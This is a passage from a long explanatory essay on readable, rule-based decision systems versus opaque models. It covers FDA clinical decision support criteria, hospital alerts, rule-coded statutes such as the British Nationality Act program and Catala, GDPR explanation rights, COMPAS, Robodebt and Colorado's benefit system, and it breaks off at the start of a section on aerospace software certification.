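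Nearly all American hospitals have the means to run rule-based checks, but it is hard to say exactly how much they use them. The US government's health IT office reported that 96 per cent of non-federal acute care hospitals, and 78 per cent of office-based doctors, had a certified electronic record system in 2021. The certification programme includes a test for drug-interaction and allergy checks. These figures do not show which alerts a hospital has switched on or how many rules its own staff have added.

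Hospitals can write their rules in a language made for the purpose. The oldest widely known one is Arden Syntax, which a group of specialists in medical computing met to design in 1989. It puts each rule in a separate file, called a medical logic module. For the propranolol alert, one part of the file would state the event that triggers the rule (a new drug order), the data it needs, the condition to test and the message to show. Another part holds the rule's author, version and date. A third has room for its purpose, an explanation and citations. The tetracycline rule's missing reason could be recorded there, though somebody would still have to write it.

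Arden modules are hard to move between hospitals because the instructions for fetching data depend on the local database. The designers put those instructions in curly braces, so users call this the curly braces problem. Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a newer standard, reduces the problem by using shared definitions of clinical data. Hospitals and public agencies can use CQL both to write alerts and to measure how often doctors gave the recommended care. The agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, adopted CQL for its electronic quality measures in 2019.

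In all of these languages a word such as "asthma" stands for a list of codes, and the rule works only if the list is right. In 2016, Adam Wright and colleagues described an alert at a Boston hospital that reminded doctors to order thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. After somebody changed the drug's internal code in another part of the system, the alert stopped appearing for patients who started the drug under the new code. It still worked for patients with the old code, so the number of alerts fell slowly and nobody noticed for years, even though the rule itself was as readable as before. Of 29 chief medical information officers whom the researchers surveyed, 27 had seen at least one failure of decision support in their own hospitals.

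### How software escapes regulation as a device

American law rewards software whose recommendations a clinician can check. In 2016 Congress amended the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act so that some decision support no longer counts as a medical device. Its maker does not have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

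1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
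4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they make a decision about a patient.

The guidance is not binding. Software that fails a criterion remains a device, which does not make it illegal, but its maker may have to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness to FDA before selling it. FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

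Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full text, includes the asthma and beta-blocker alert from the two-rule system among FDA's examples. The alert meets the first three criteria, so the fourth determines whether it is regulated.

For Criterion 4, FDA recommends that the maker state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. The maker should also list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and how good the data need to be. A plain-language description should cover the general method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the software suits their own patients. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected. FDA adds that it helps doctors to see how the logic applied to the patient, such as which facts matched which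 conditions in a guideline.

One example that passes is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their conditions, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. This is close to a MYCIN trace with sources attached. FDA also wants evidence that a trace does not contain, especially about how the recommendations performed in testing. But it does not ask the maker to express every step as a rule, so a doctor could receive everything on FDA's list and still be unable to redo the calculation.

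### Alarms and images

A sepsis alarm fails Criterion 4 even if it uses only a few short rules. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and FDA thinks a doctor with so little time is unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency is also worried about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared, and FDA holds that both are more likely when the decision is urgent.

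The time limit can mean that FDA regulates only one of two otherwise identical programs. FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, but the same software is a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. A program can also go unregulated if it flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a form of the digitalis that Swartout's program dealt with. A program that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk cannot, partly because poisoning is an emergency.

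FDA has not said how urgent a decision must be to count as "time-critical". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency left the term undefined in 2022 and again when it moved the time limit from its discussion of Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. Many decisions on a hospital ward are less urgent than treating a heart attack but more urgent than checking cholesterol, and the makers of software for them have to guess which ones count.

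Criterion 1 applies regardless of whether anyone can follow the software's reasoning. One of FDA's examples is a program that takes five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a patient's record, identifies a possible irregularity and recommends further tests. A nurse could check the five numbers by hand, but the program is still a device because FDA treats repeated measurements of this kind as a pattern. FDA counts a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but not a stream of readings from a glucose monitor.

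A program that measured the width of a mole in a photograph and advised referral above 6 millimetres would apply a rule that anyone could read, but FDA would still class it as a device because it analysed a medical image. A doctor could not tell from the rule whether the program had found the mole's edge. Software can, however, use the findings in a radiologist's report on a scan without failing Criterion 1, because the radiologist has already interpreted the image.

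### Learned models can pass

FDA's four criteria do not exclude machine learning. Where the agency asks makers to describe their general method, it lists "AI/ML techniques" alongside expert panels and statistical modelling. Apart from that mention, FDA gives makers of neural networks little help on how to satisfy Criterion 4, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

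In one FDA example, developers trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings. The software is a device because its maker does not adequately disclose which facts it considers, how the training and test data differed, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. This is so even though the use is not urgent and the software does not take images as input. A second example ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies, and FDA mentions no machine learning in it. It is also a device, because the doctor cannot get the full study reports or see which studies best matched the patient. A similar program for cancer drugs provides both and is not a device.

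Both failures result from what the maker left out. A points score fitted to data by a computer could pass quite easily, since the doctor can see every variable and its weight. The key variables in a neural network would be harder to identify. Its maker could list the ones that seemed most influential, but would need a separate method to find them, and the doctor would then be relying on that method as well. The FDA has not said whether such a list would be enough.

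### The asthma rule in the pneumonia data

The best-known case for readable models in medicine began with a 1990s American project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

Neural networks gave the best predictions. Given a randomly chosen patient who died and another who survived, the best network assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another researcher had used the same data to train a system that produced readable rules, and one of the rules was that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

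The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept their death rate low. The team decided that the neural networks, although more accurate, were too risky to use on patients.

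Ordinary testing would not have caught this. Researchers usually test a model on patients held out of the training data. The asthma patients among them had also received intensive care, so a network that predicted a low risk for them would have been right, and its score would have gone up. Somebody who already suspected a problem with asthma could have found it by running the network on the same patient with and without asthma. Caruana and colleagues were more worried about patterns that nobody would think to check.

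Their 2015 model was meant to bring such patterns into view. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, plus a few from pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, xⱼ is a fact such as age, and fⱼ is a curve that the computer fits to the data. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. A doctor can look at the curve for age on its own and see how much the model adds to the risk at 50 or 80. For a yes-or-no fact such as asthma, the curve is a single step up or down.

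When the researchers fitted this model to the records of 14,199 patients, it predicted deaths about as well as a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. It also relearned the asthma pattern, which was visible as a step down in risk. The model gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain too, probably for the same reason. A doctor who objects to one of these terms can set it to zero. That is safer than deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model, which might then attribute asthma's effect to related facts, such as the patient's medicines.

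The case is persuasive, but it shows less than people sometimes claim. Readable rules let the researchers see the pattern, but they also needed someone who knew that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. An equally false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would probably have gone unnoticed. The rules came from a different model of the same data and did not replace the network, but they were useful as a warning about what the network had probably learned.

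### Alerts that doctors dismiss

The pneumonia example depends on an expert reading the model and thinking about it, which often doesn't happen with everyday alerts. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts shown to doctors prescribing for outpatients in the Boston area. The doctors overrode 53 per cent of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. They judged 92 per cent of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, which often concern a drug the patient has already taken without harm, but only 12 per cent for warnings about patients with poor kidney function.

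The main cause is the number of irrelevant alerts. The rule "if the patient is allergic to the drug, raise an alert" is clear, but it also triggers when somebody has recorded an upset stomach as an allergy. After a few dozen of these alerts, a doctor learns to dismiss them without reading them. The hospital has a readable rule and a complete log, but the doctor has not reviewed the basis for the alerts. Criterion 4 concerns whether the software enables a professional to do that review, and can't ensure that they do it.

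Hospitals could stop doctors from overriding alerts, but this can also endanger patients. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested the approach on orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. One group of clinicians received an alert that was nearly impossible to override, while the other had the hospital's usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians who received the strict alert dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent in the other group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. Some overrides therefore protect patients, but the Boston results on kidney function suggest that doctors are not very good at telling which alerts to override.

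### Where doctors accept opaque models

Doctors do not insist on readable reasons for everything, since there is a market for neural networks that read scans. FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices was last revised on 4 September 2026, according to the agency's update log, *CDRH New* (2026). The list then had 1,614 entries, 76 per cent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide. That share agrees with AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a news report on a study of the 1,430 devices authorised from 1995 to 2025. Nine of those devices were in pathology, although pathologists also work with images, and none were in psychiatry.

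The list is a poor guide to what doctors prefer. It counts authorisations, so a product that no hospital ever bought has the same weight as one in daily use. Few of the makers have tested whether their products improve patients' health. The list also leaves out decision support that meets all four criteria, because that software needs no authorisation. An AI program that analyses X-rays is a device and does need it, so part of radiology's 76 per cent results from how Congress defined a device.

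Even with those reservations, well over a thousand authorised radiology products are hard to reconcile with a general preference for readable reasoning. Scans are a special case for two reasons. Nobody has managed to write if-then rules that recognise a tumour from the brightness of millions of pixels, so there was never a readable program of similar quality to choose. A radiologist can also check the software's answer without following its steps, for example by looking at a spot it has marked on the lung. This helps less when the software marks nothing, because the radiologist then has to read the whole scan to check.

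The preference for inspectable rules is well justified in prescribing checks, guideline-based treatment, preventive reminders and chemotherapy protocols. In these tasks the facts are already in the record as words or single numbers, somebody has written down the medical knowledge, and the doctor usually has a minute to disagree. The preference is harder to justify for risk prediction, because no expert can write down the right weights from memory. The pneumonia model suggests that a hospital can sometimes let a computer find the weights and still read the result, which is worth trying before accepting an opaque model. For scans and heart traces, the preference has largely disappeared. In emergencies, a readable rule still helps whoever reviews the alarm the next morning, but the doctor at the bedside has to trust that somebody tested it properly.

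## Law: decisions that must carry their reasons

The law treats the reasons for a public authority's decision as part of the decision. If an official gives no reasons, or bad ones, a court may set the decision aside even when the outcome was correct. An authority therefore often cannot defend a decision by showing how often its software is right, as a hospital can with software that reads scans.

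### The right result on the wrong grounds

The managers of an American utility company bought shares in it while it was being reorganised. In the early 1940s the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, barred them from exchanging those shares for shares in the new company. The Commission relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in the managers' position. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order and sent the case back, holding that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. The Commission reissued the order, this time citing its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

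English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes require them for many decisions and judges require them for others. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court cancelled planning permission for about 600 homes in a protected landscape near Dover because the council's committee had gone against its own planning officers' advice without properly explaining why. However, English and German courts can leave a decision standing if a defect in its reasons clearly made no difference to the outcome.

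Reasons for a decision let the person affected judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and they let a court check that the official had the power to make that decision. To check this, the court needs to know the legal authority for each step as well as what caused the decision. A rule-based system can record that authority alongside its rules.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known attempt to turn a statute into rules. Their group at Imperial College London chose a controversial new law that no court had yet interpreted. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules. The group ran about 150 of them, covering the acquisition of citizenship, on a microcomputer with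 128 kilobytes of memory.

MYCIN's builders had to extract their rules from specialists in long interviews. Sadri could start from a text that Parliament had already written in something close to if-then form. Under section 1(1) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* (1981), as originally enacted, a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement is a British citizen if at the time of the birth the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the United Kingdom. Commencement was 1 January 1983, and births on that day count. In slightly simplified wording, the program's rules for this provision are:

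- **Section 1(1).** IF a person was born in the United Kingdom AND the date of birth is on or after commencement AND the person has a qualifying parent on that date, THEN the person acquires British citizenship on that date under section 1(1).
- **Section 1(1)(a).** IF someone is the person's parent AND is a British citizen on that date, THEN the person has a qualifying parent on that date.
- **Section 1(1)(b).** IF someone is the person's parent AND is settled in the United Kingdom on that date, THEN the person has a qualifying parent on that date.

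The first draft of the program concluded only that a person was a citizen. Section 1(3) lets some children register as citizens if they are *not* already citizens under subsection (1) or (2). When the group reached that section, they had to change the program to record when and under which section each person acquired citizenship.

The group wrote the rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and ran them by backward chaining. In the session they print, the question is whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the user for his date and place of birth, then for his father's name. It also has WHY and HOW commands like MYCIN's. Rearranged to run from the facts to the conclusion, the reasoning is:

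| Step | Conclusion | Source of the rule | Facts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | William became a British citizen on 1 January 1983 | Section 11(1) | The day before, he was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right of abode; nothing shows that the exception in section 11(2) applies |
| 2 | William is Peter's parent | Common knowledge | William is Peter's father |
| 3 | Peter had a qualifying parent on 3 May 1983 | Section 1(1)(a) | Steps 1 and 2 |
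| 4 | Peter acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983 | Section 1(1) | He was born in the United Kingdom on that date; step 3 |
| 5 | Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984 | The programmers' own rule linking acquiring citizenship to having it | Step 4; he was alive and had neither renounced his citizenship nor lost it |

A lawyer can check the rules against the sections in the third column. The two steps without a section need more attention. Step 2 relies on the ordinary idea that a father is a parent, but under section 50(9) as it then stood, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children. Sergot and colleagues knew this and left the condition out to keep the printed session short. Someone who had not read as far as section 50 could easily have made the same simplification by mistake.

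### What the translators had to add

Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, a convention called *negation as failure*. This works well for exceptions such as section 11(2), since a person can be treated as not covered unless an exception is known to apply.

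The same convention gives the wrong result for a baby whose parents are unknown. The program fails to prove that either parent qualified, so it concludes that neither did, treats "the contrary" as shown, and denies the baby citizenship. Parliament intended the opposite. Sergot and colleagues corrected this by requiring the program to identify both parents before it could conclude that neither qualified.

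Sergot and colleagues also had to decide when a foundling becomes a citizen. The natural reading is at birth, but the date of birth may be unknown, so they used the day the child was found. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. The team found nothing in the Act about that possibility. None of these choices is unreasonable, but a student made them while writing a program, and a reader of the trace would see each one as a rule from section 1(2).

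Under the current text of the *British Nationality Act 1981*, a child born in the United Kingdom to a member of the armed forces is also a British citizen, whatever the parent's nationality. The 1983 rule base would not identify that child as a citizen.

### "Settled" and "good character"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used *open texture* to describe how general words have clear central cases and uncertain borders. The program reduces each legal term to simpler ones until it reaches terms that the Act leaves undefined, for which it needs an answer from the user. For vague terms, the group chose to assume that the condition was met and attach it to the result, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This makes the assumption explicit, but the official must still decide whether the condition is met, which is the hardest part of the case.

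Section 50 defines a person as "settled" if they ordinarily live in the United Kingdom and the "immigration laws" place no restriction on the "period" of their stay. The Court of Appeal's *Antoine Lucas Roehrig, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2024) still depended on the meaning of those words. Roehrig was born in the United Kingdom on 20 October 2000 to a French mother who had lived and worked there since 1995 under European free-movement rights. Until 1 October 2000 the Home Office treated parents like her as settled. It then decided that it had been applying the law wrongly, and later refused Roehrig a passport.

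His lawyers argued that European free-movement rights were not "immigration laws", and that a right to stay for as long as one is a worker does not restrict the "period" of the stay, because nobody can say when it will end. Lady Justice Macur rejected both arguments. His mother could have applied shortly before the birth to have a residence permit endorsed with permission to remain indefinitely, but she did not.

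The change of reading also cast doubt on the citizenship of everyone born before October 2000 whose claim depended on the old one. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported that the Home Office paused first passport applications from this group in March 2023. The Home Office factsheet *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Act* (2023) explains that Parliament then passed a law confirming that they had been citizens all along. For more than 17 years, therefore, an official following official policy could have told the program that such a parent was settled and got a trace with no faulty step, even though the answer relied on a doubtful reading of the law.

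Applicants for naturalisation must be of "good character". *British Nationality* (Eagle, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirmed that no primary legislation defines the term and that changes to the policy are at the Home Secretary's discretion. Officials work from guidance, which they could turn into rules more easily than the Act. Under the guidance in force from February 2025, they should normally refuse anyone who had entered the country illegally. The High Court upheld that policy in 2026. According to *High Court upholds Home Office's 'good character' policy of refusing citizenship*, a note by the law firm Gherson, the court held that setting the standard of conduct was for the Home Secretary and not the courts. By then the Home Office had replaced the guidance with a seventh version, *Good character requirement* (2026). A program could follow each version exactly,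 but an official would still have to decide when a case is not "normal".

### Catala, OpenFisca and rules as code

Most modern work concentrates on tax and benefits, where the law is already largely arithmetic and there are millions of cases. Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, is designed for this kind of law. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced it in 2021. A programmer and a lawyer work through the statute together and write each piece of code beneath the passage it implements, so either can check the code against the text.

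Catala also follows the way legislators write, which is to state a general rule and put the exceptions somewhere else, often many pages later. Its basic expression has the form

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j ⊢ c⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule and c is its result. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its result. If none applies and j is true, it uses c. If two apply at once, it stops with an error and does not silently choose between them. That is useful because a conflict between two exceptions is usually a question for a lawyer. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. The French tax authority has since worked with Inria on rewriting the income tax calculation in Catala.

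OpenFisca is a free rules engine that began in France in 2011 and has since spread beyond it. Each quantity it calculates, such as a housing allowance, has a formula with a start date and a reference to the legislation. The dates let an analyst recalculate what a family was due in an earlier year, or test a reform before Parliament votes on it. Public bodies have used OpenFisca to build websites where people can check their entitlements.

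The broader movement is known as *rules as code*. Its supporters want governments to publish an official version of a law that computers can run, preferably written together with the text so that drafters can find gaps before the law takes effect. The idea that such a program could help with drafting came up in January 1984, when Sergot and colleagues first showed theirs to Home Office officials who had worked on the British Nationality Act. New Zealand ran an early trial in 2018, and New South Wales published its rules on community gambling, such as raffles, as both text and code in 2020. Where the versions differ, courts will normally follow the text, so the coded version's accuracy depends on how well its author interpreted the law.

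### Different coders, different laws

Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues tested how much coders' readings of the same law vary in a two-week experiment reported in 2021. Legally trained coders independently translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into a formal language. Agreeing on key terms beforehand made their rules considerably more alike, but they still interpreted the provisions differently. The researchers attributed the differences to the difficulty of interpreting statutes, how finely each coder broke up the text, and limits of the coding language. They also separated checking whether a rule runs and follows the language's conventions from checking whether it states the law correctly. Programmers tend to combine these checks, but a rule can pass the first and fail the second.

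Programmers have to interpret even a simple rule before they can encode it. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds of a car on an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits, and had each write a program to issue tickets. Some programs issued none. Others issued a ticket for every reading above the limit, so a driver who went slightly too fast for a minute got dozens. The programmers knew the speed limits but had to decide for themselves what counted as one offence and how much leeway to allow.

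Adding a lawyer to the team doesn't reliably solve the problem. In 2024 Nel Escher and colleagues reported on 15 teams that turned part of American bankruptcy law into software. Six teams included legal experts, but most of those six teams' tools still gave wrong advice, often by applying a harsher standard than the law required, because the lawyers and programmers had misunderstood each other.

These experiments were small, and a government department would have more time and more reviewers. Still, they suggest that writing law as rules moves human judgement to an earlier stage rather than removing it. One person's choice when writing a rule then applies to every later case. Readable rules let a second lawyer find that choice and dispute it.

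### A right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person consents. For decisions based on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

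Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. The company that produced the assessment told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. Yet the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

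An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman being scored should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula. The CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data about her would have changed the result.

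Neither MYCIN's full trace nor a printout of 500 nationality rules would be an adequate explanation by that test. An opaque model might pass, since a company can change the inputs, run the model again and report what happens. But the explanation has to describe what the model actually did, and the company cannot use the model's complexity as an excuse. European law therefore does not require transparent inference, but a company that cannot find out how its model reached a result would struggle to comply.

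A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases. A credit agency also cannot avoid Article 22 just because another company makes the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under a 2023 judgment the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it.

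France is stricter with its public authorities. A person who receives an individual decision based on an algorithm can ask which data the algorithm used, where the data came from, what weights it applied to their case and what operations it performed. In 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, added that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. A neural network frozen after training doesn't revise its rules in use, but the body must also be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to the person's case, which is much easier with a rule base.

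Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand that whoever used the system clearly explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its own date arguably did not move, but it depends on those rules' definition of a high-risk system. Few people are likely to benefit from it before December 2027.

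### A secret that was not complicated

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the appeal of a defendant who could not see how his risk scores had been calculated. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores that rated him high risk, from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge them because the tool's maker, Northpointe, treated the weight given to each factor as a trade secret.

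The court allowed the use of COMPAS, reasoning that Loomis could check the facts behind his scores because they came from public records and his own answers. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports to warn them that the method is secret and that studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

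The method seems to have been quite simple. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violent reoffending score as a weighted sum of five items, including age and history of violence, but doesn't give the weights. A defence lawyer who had them could have redone the sum on paper. Researchers dispute how well COMPAS predicts, but Loomis would have faced the same difficulty even if its predictions were perfect. A readable model doesn't help a defendant if its owner keeps it secret, and the remedy in Loomis's case would have been an order for disclosure.

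### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed badly even though its rule was easy to understand. From 2015 the government looked for welfare recipients it had overpaid by comparing the earnings they had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If a recipient did not supply better evidence, such as payslips that might be several years old, the system divided the total by the number of fortnights.

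Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13. The year's earnings are A$26,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The person had no income while on benefit and was entitled to the full A$600 each time. The averaging produces a different result:

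| Step | What the system does | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the year's earnings | Tax office record | A$26,000 |
| 2 | Divides them by 26 | None | A$1,000 in every fortnight |
| 3 | Applies the income test | Social security law | A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$175 due per fortnight |
| 4 | Claims back the difference for 13 fortnights | Social security law | 13 × A$425 = A$5,525 |

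The person owes nothing but receives a demand for A$5,525. Every step is readable and the arithmetic is correct. The mistake is in step 2, which treats an average as evidence of what the person earned in a particular fortnight. No provision of social security law allowed that, so the step has no entry in the source column. The nationality program also had steps with no source entry, but those were harmless simplifications, while this one produced the whole debt.

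In July 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. Lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. By the time the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had accepted that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It agreed to repay the roughly A$751 million it had collected and to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second claim.

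The readable rule did help people find the error. By early 2017, recipients and journalists were publicly explaining what was wrong with averaging. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, began ruling that averaging did not prove a debt. A neural network that estimated fortnightly earnings would have made the fault harder to identify, although a judge could still have asked for evidence of the debt.

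But the government went on using averages as its only evidence until November 2019. The tribunal did not publish Carney's rulings, and the government did not appeal against them, so no higher court examined the method. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reviewed the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled him. An independent reviewer had therefore read the rules and still missed the question of whether they were lawful. The Commission's 57 recommendations included opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts and providing a clear way to challenge automated decisions. The second probably matters more, because in this case many people already knew the rule.

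### Colorado's benefit rules

Australian officials chose their unlawful rule, but programmers in Colorado apparently introduced unlawful rules by accident. In September 2004 the state began using a new computer system to decide who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, reports that programmers put about 900 incorrect rules into the system over the next two and a half years, and that it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

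One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law. Another refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law. Citron's main objection was constitutional. An agency normally has to announce a rule change and let the public comment, but here programmers had changed policy without anyone noticing. She recommended that agencies publish their systems' rules, test them before use, and have the systems record which rules produced each decision.

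Anyone who compared one of these 900 rules with the law would have seen the mistake, but the rules stayed in use for months or years because hardly anyone outside the project could read them. The affected families saw the refusal but not the code behind it. Inspectable rules help correct errors only if somebody with legal knowledge reads them and has the power to stop the system. Colorado went a long time without such a reader, and Australia lacked one with the power to stop the system.

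### Language models in legal work

None of this has led agencies to let neural networks calculate tax or benefits. Parliament has fixed the formula, so a model trained on past cases could at best reproduce it. Language models have entered other legal work, mainly where a person checks the text before it has any effect. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, 30 per cent of respondents said their offices used AI tools, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, and the share has almost certainly grown since. Lawyers use them to search, summarise and draft, and some researchers use them to translate statutes into logic. The checking sometimes fails. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm US$5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and courts in many countries have since dealt with similar filings.

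Agencies use them in much the same way. The Home Office tested two tools on asylum cases, one that summarises interviews and another that searches policy and country information. Its 2025 evaluation estimated that the first saved 23 minutes per case and the second 37 minutes per search. It also found that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview, and the team removed those from the trial. An official still decides whether to grant asylum and writes the reasons. But if a summary omits a detail that would have changed the decision, nothing in the written reasons will show that it is missing.

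A language model can also write the reasons after a person or another program has chosen the outcome. The text might cite the right sections and persuade an appeal court. But under the principle in *Chenery*, the court is supposed to judge the grounds on which the agency acted, and a justification written afterwards is not evidence of those grounds.

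## Aerospace: behaviour traced to written requirements

Aircraft certifiers do most of their checking before a design carries passengers, while a court reviewing a benefits decision or a doctor questioning an alert looks at one result after the program has produced it. Once certifiers approve a design, every aircraft of that type flies with the same software, which constantly makes small adjustments that no person reviews. Accident investigators would like a trace of those adjustments, but certifiers need evidence about situations that have not happened yet.

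Regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate such a figure for software by running it. Certifiers therefore examine how engineers wrote and checked the program, as well as its test results.

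Most of this software is unlike MYCIN. An autopilot is usually a fixed program that engineers write from requirements, with no inference engine. Much of the code uses equations instead of if-then rules, for instance to set how far to move the elevator when the nose drops. A certifier can follow the links from requirements to code and tests, which are called *traceability*.

### From a hazard to a line of code

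The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA both accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Before developers apply it, safety engineers work out what would happen if each function failed or did the wrong thing. The worst outcome sets the *assurance level*, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

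| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How much of the code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
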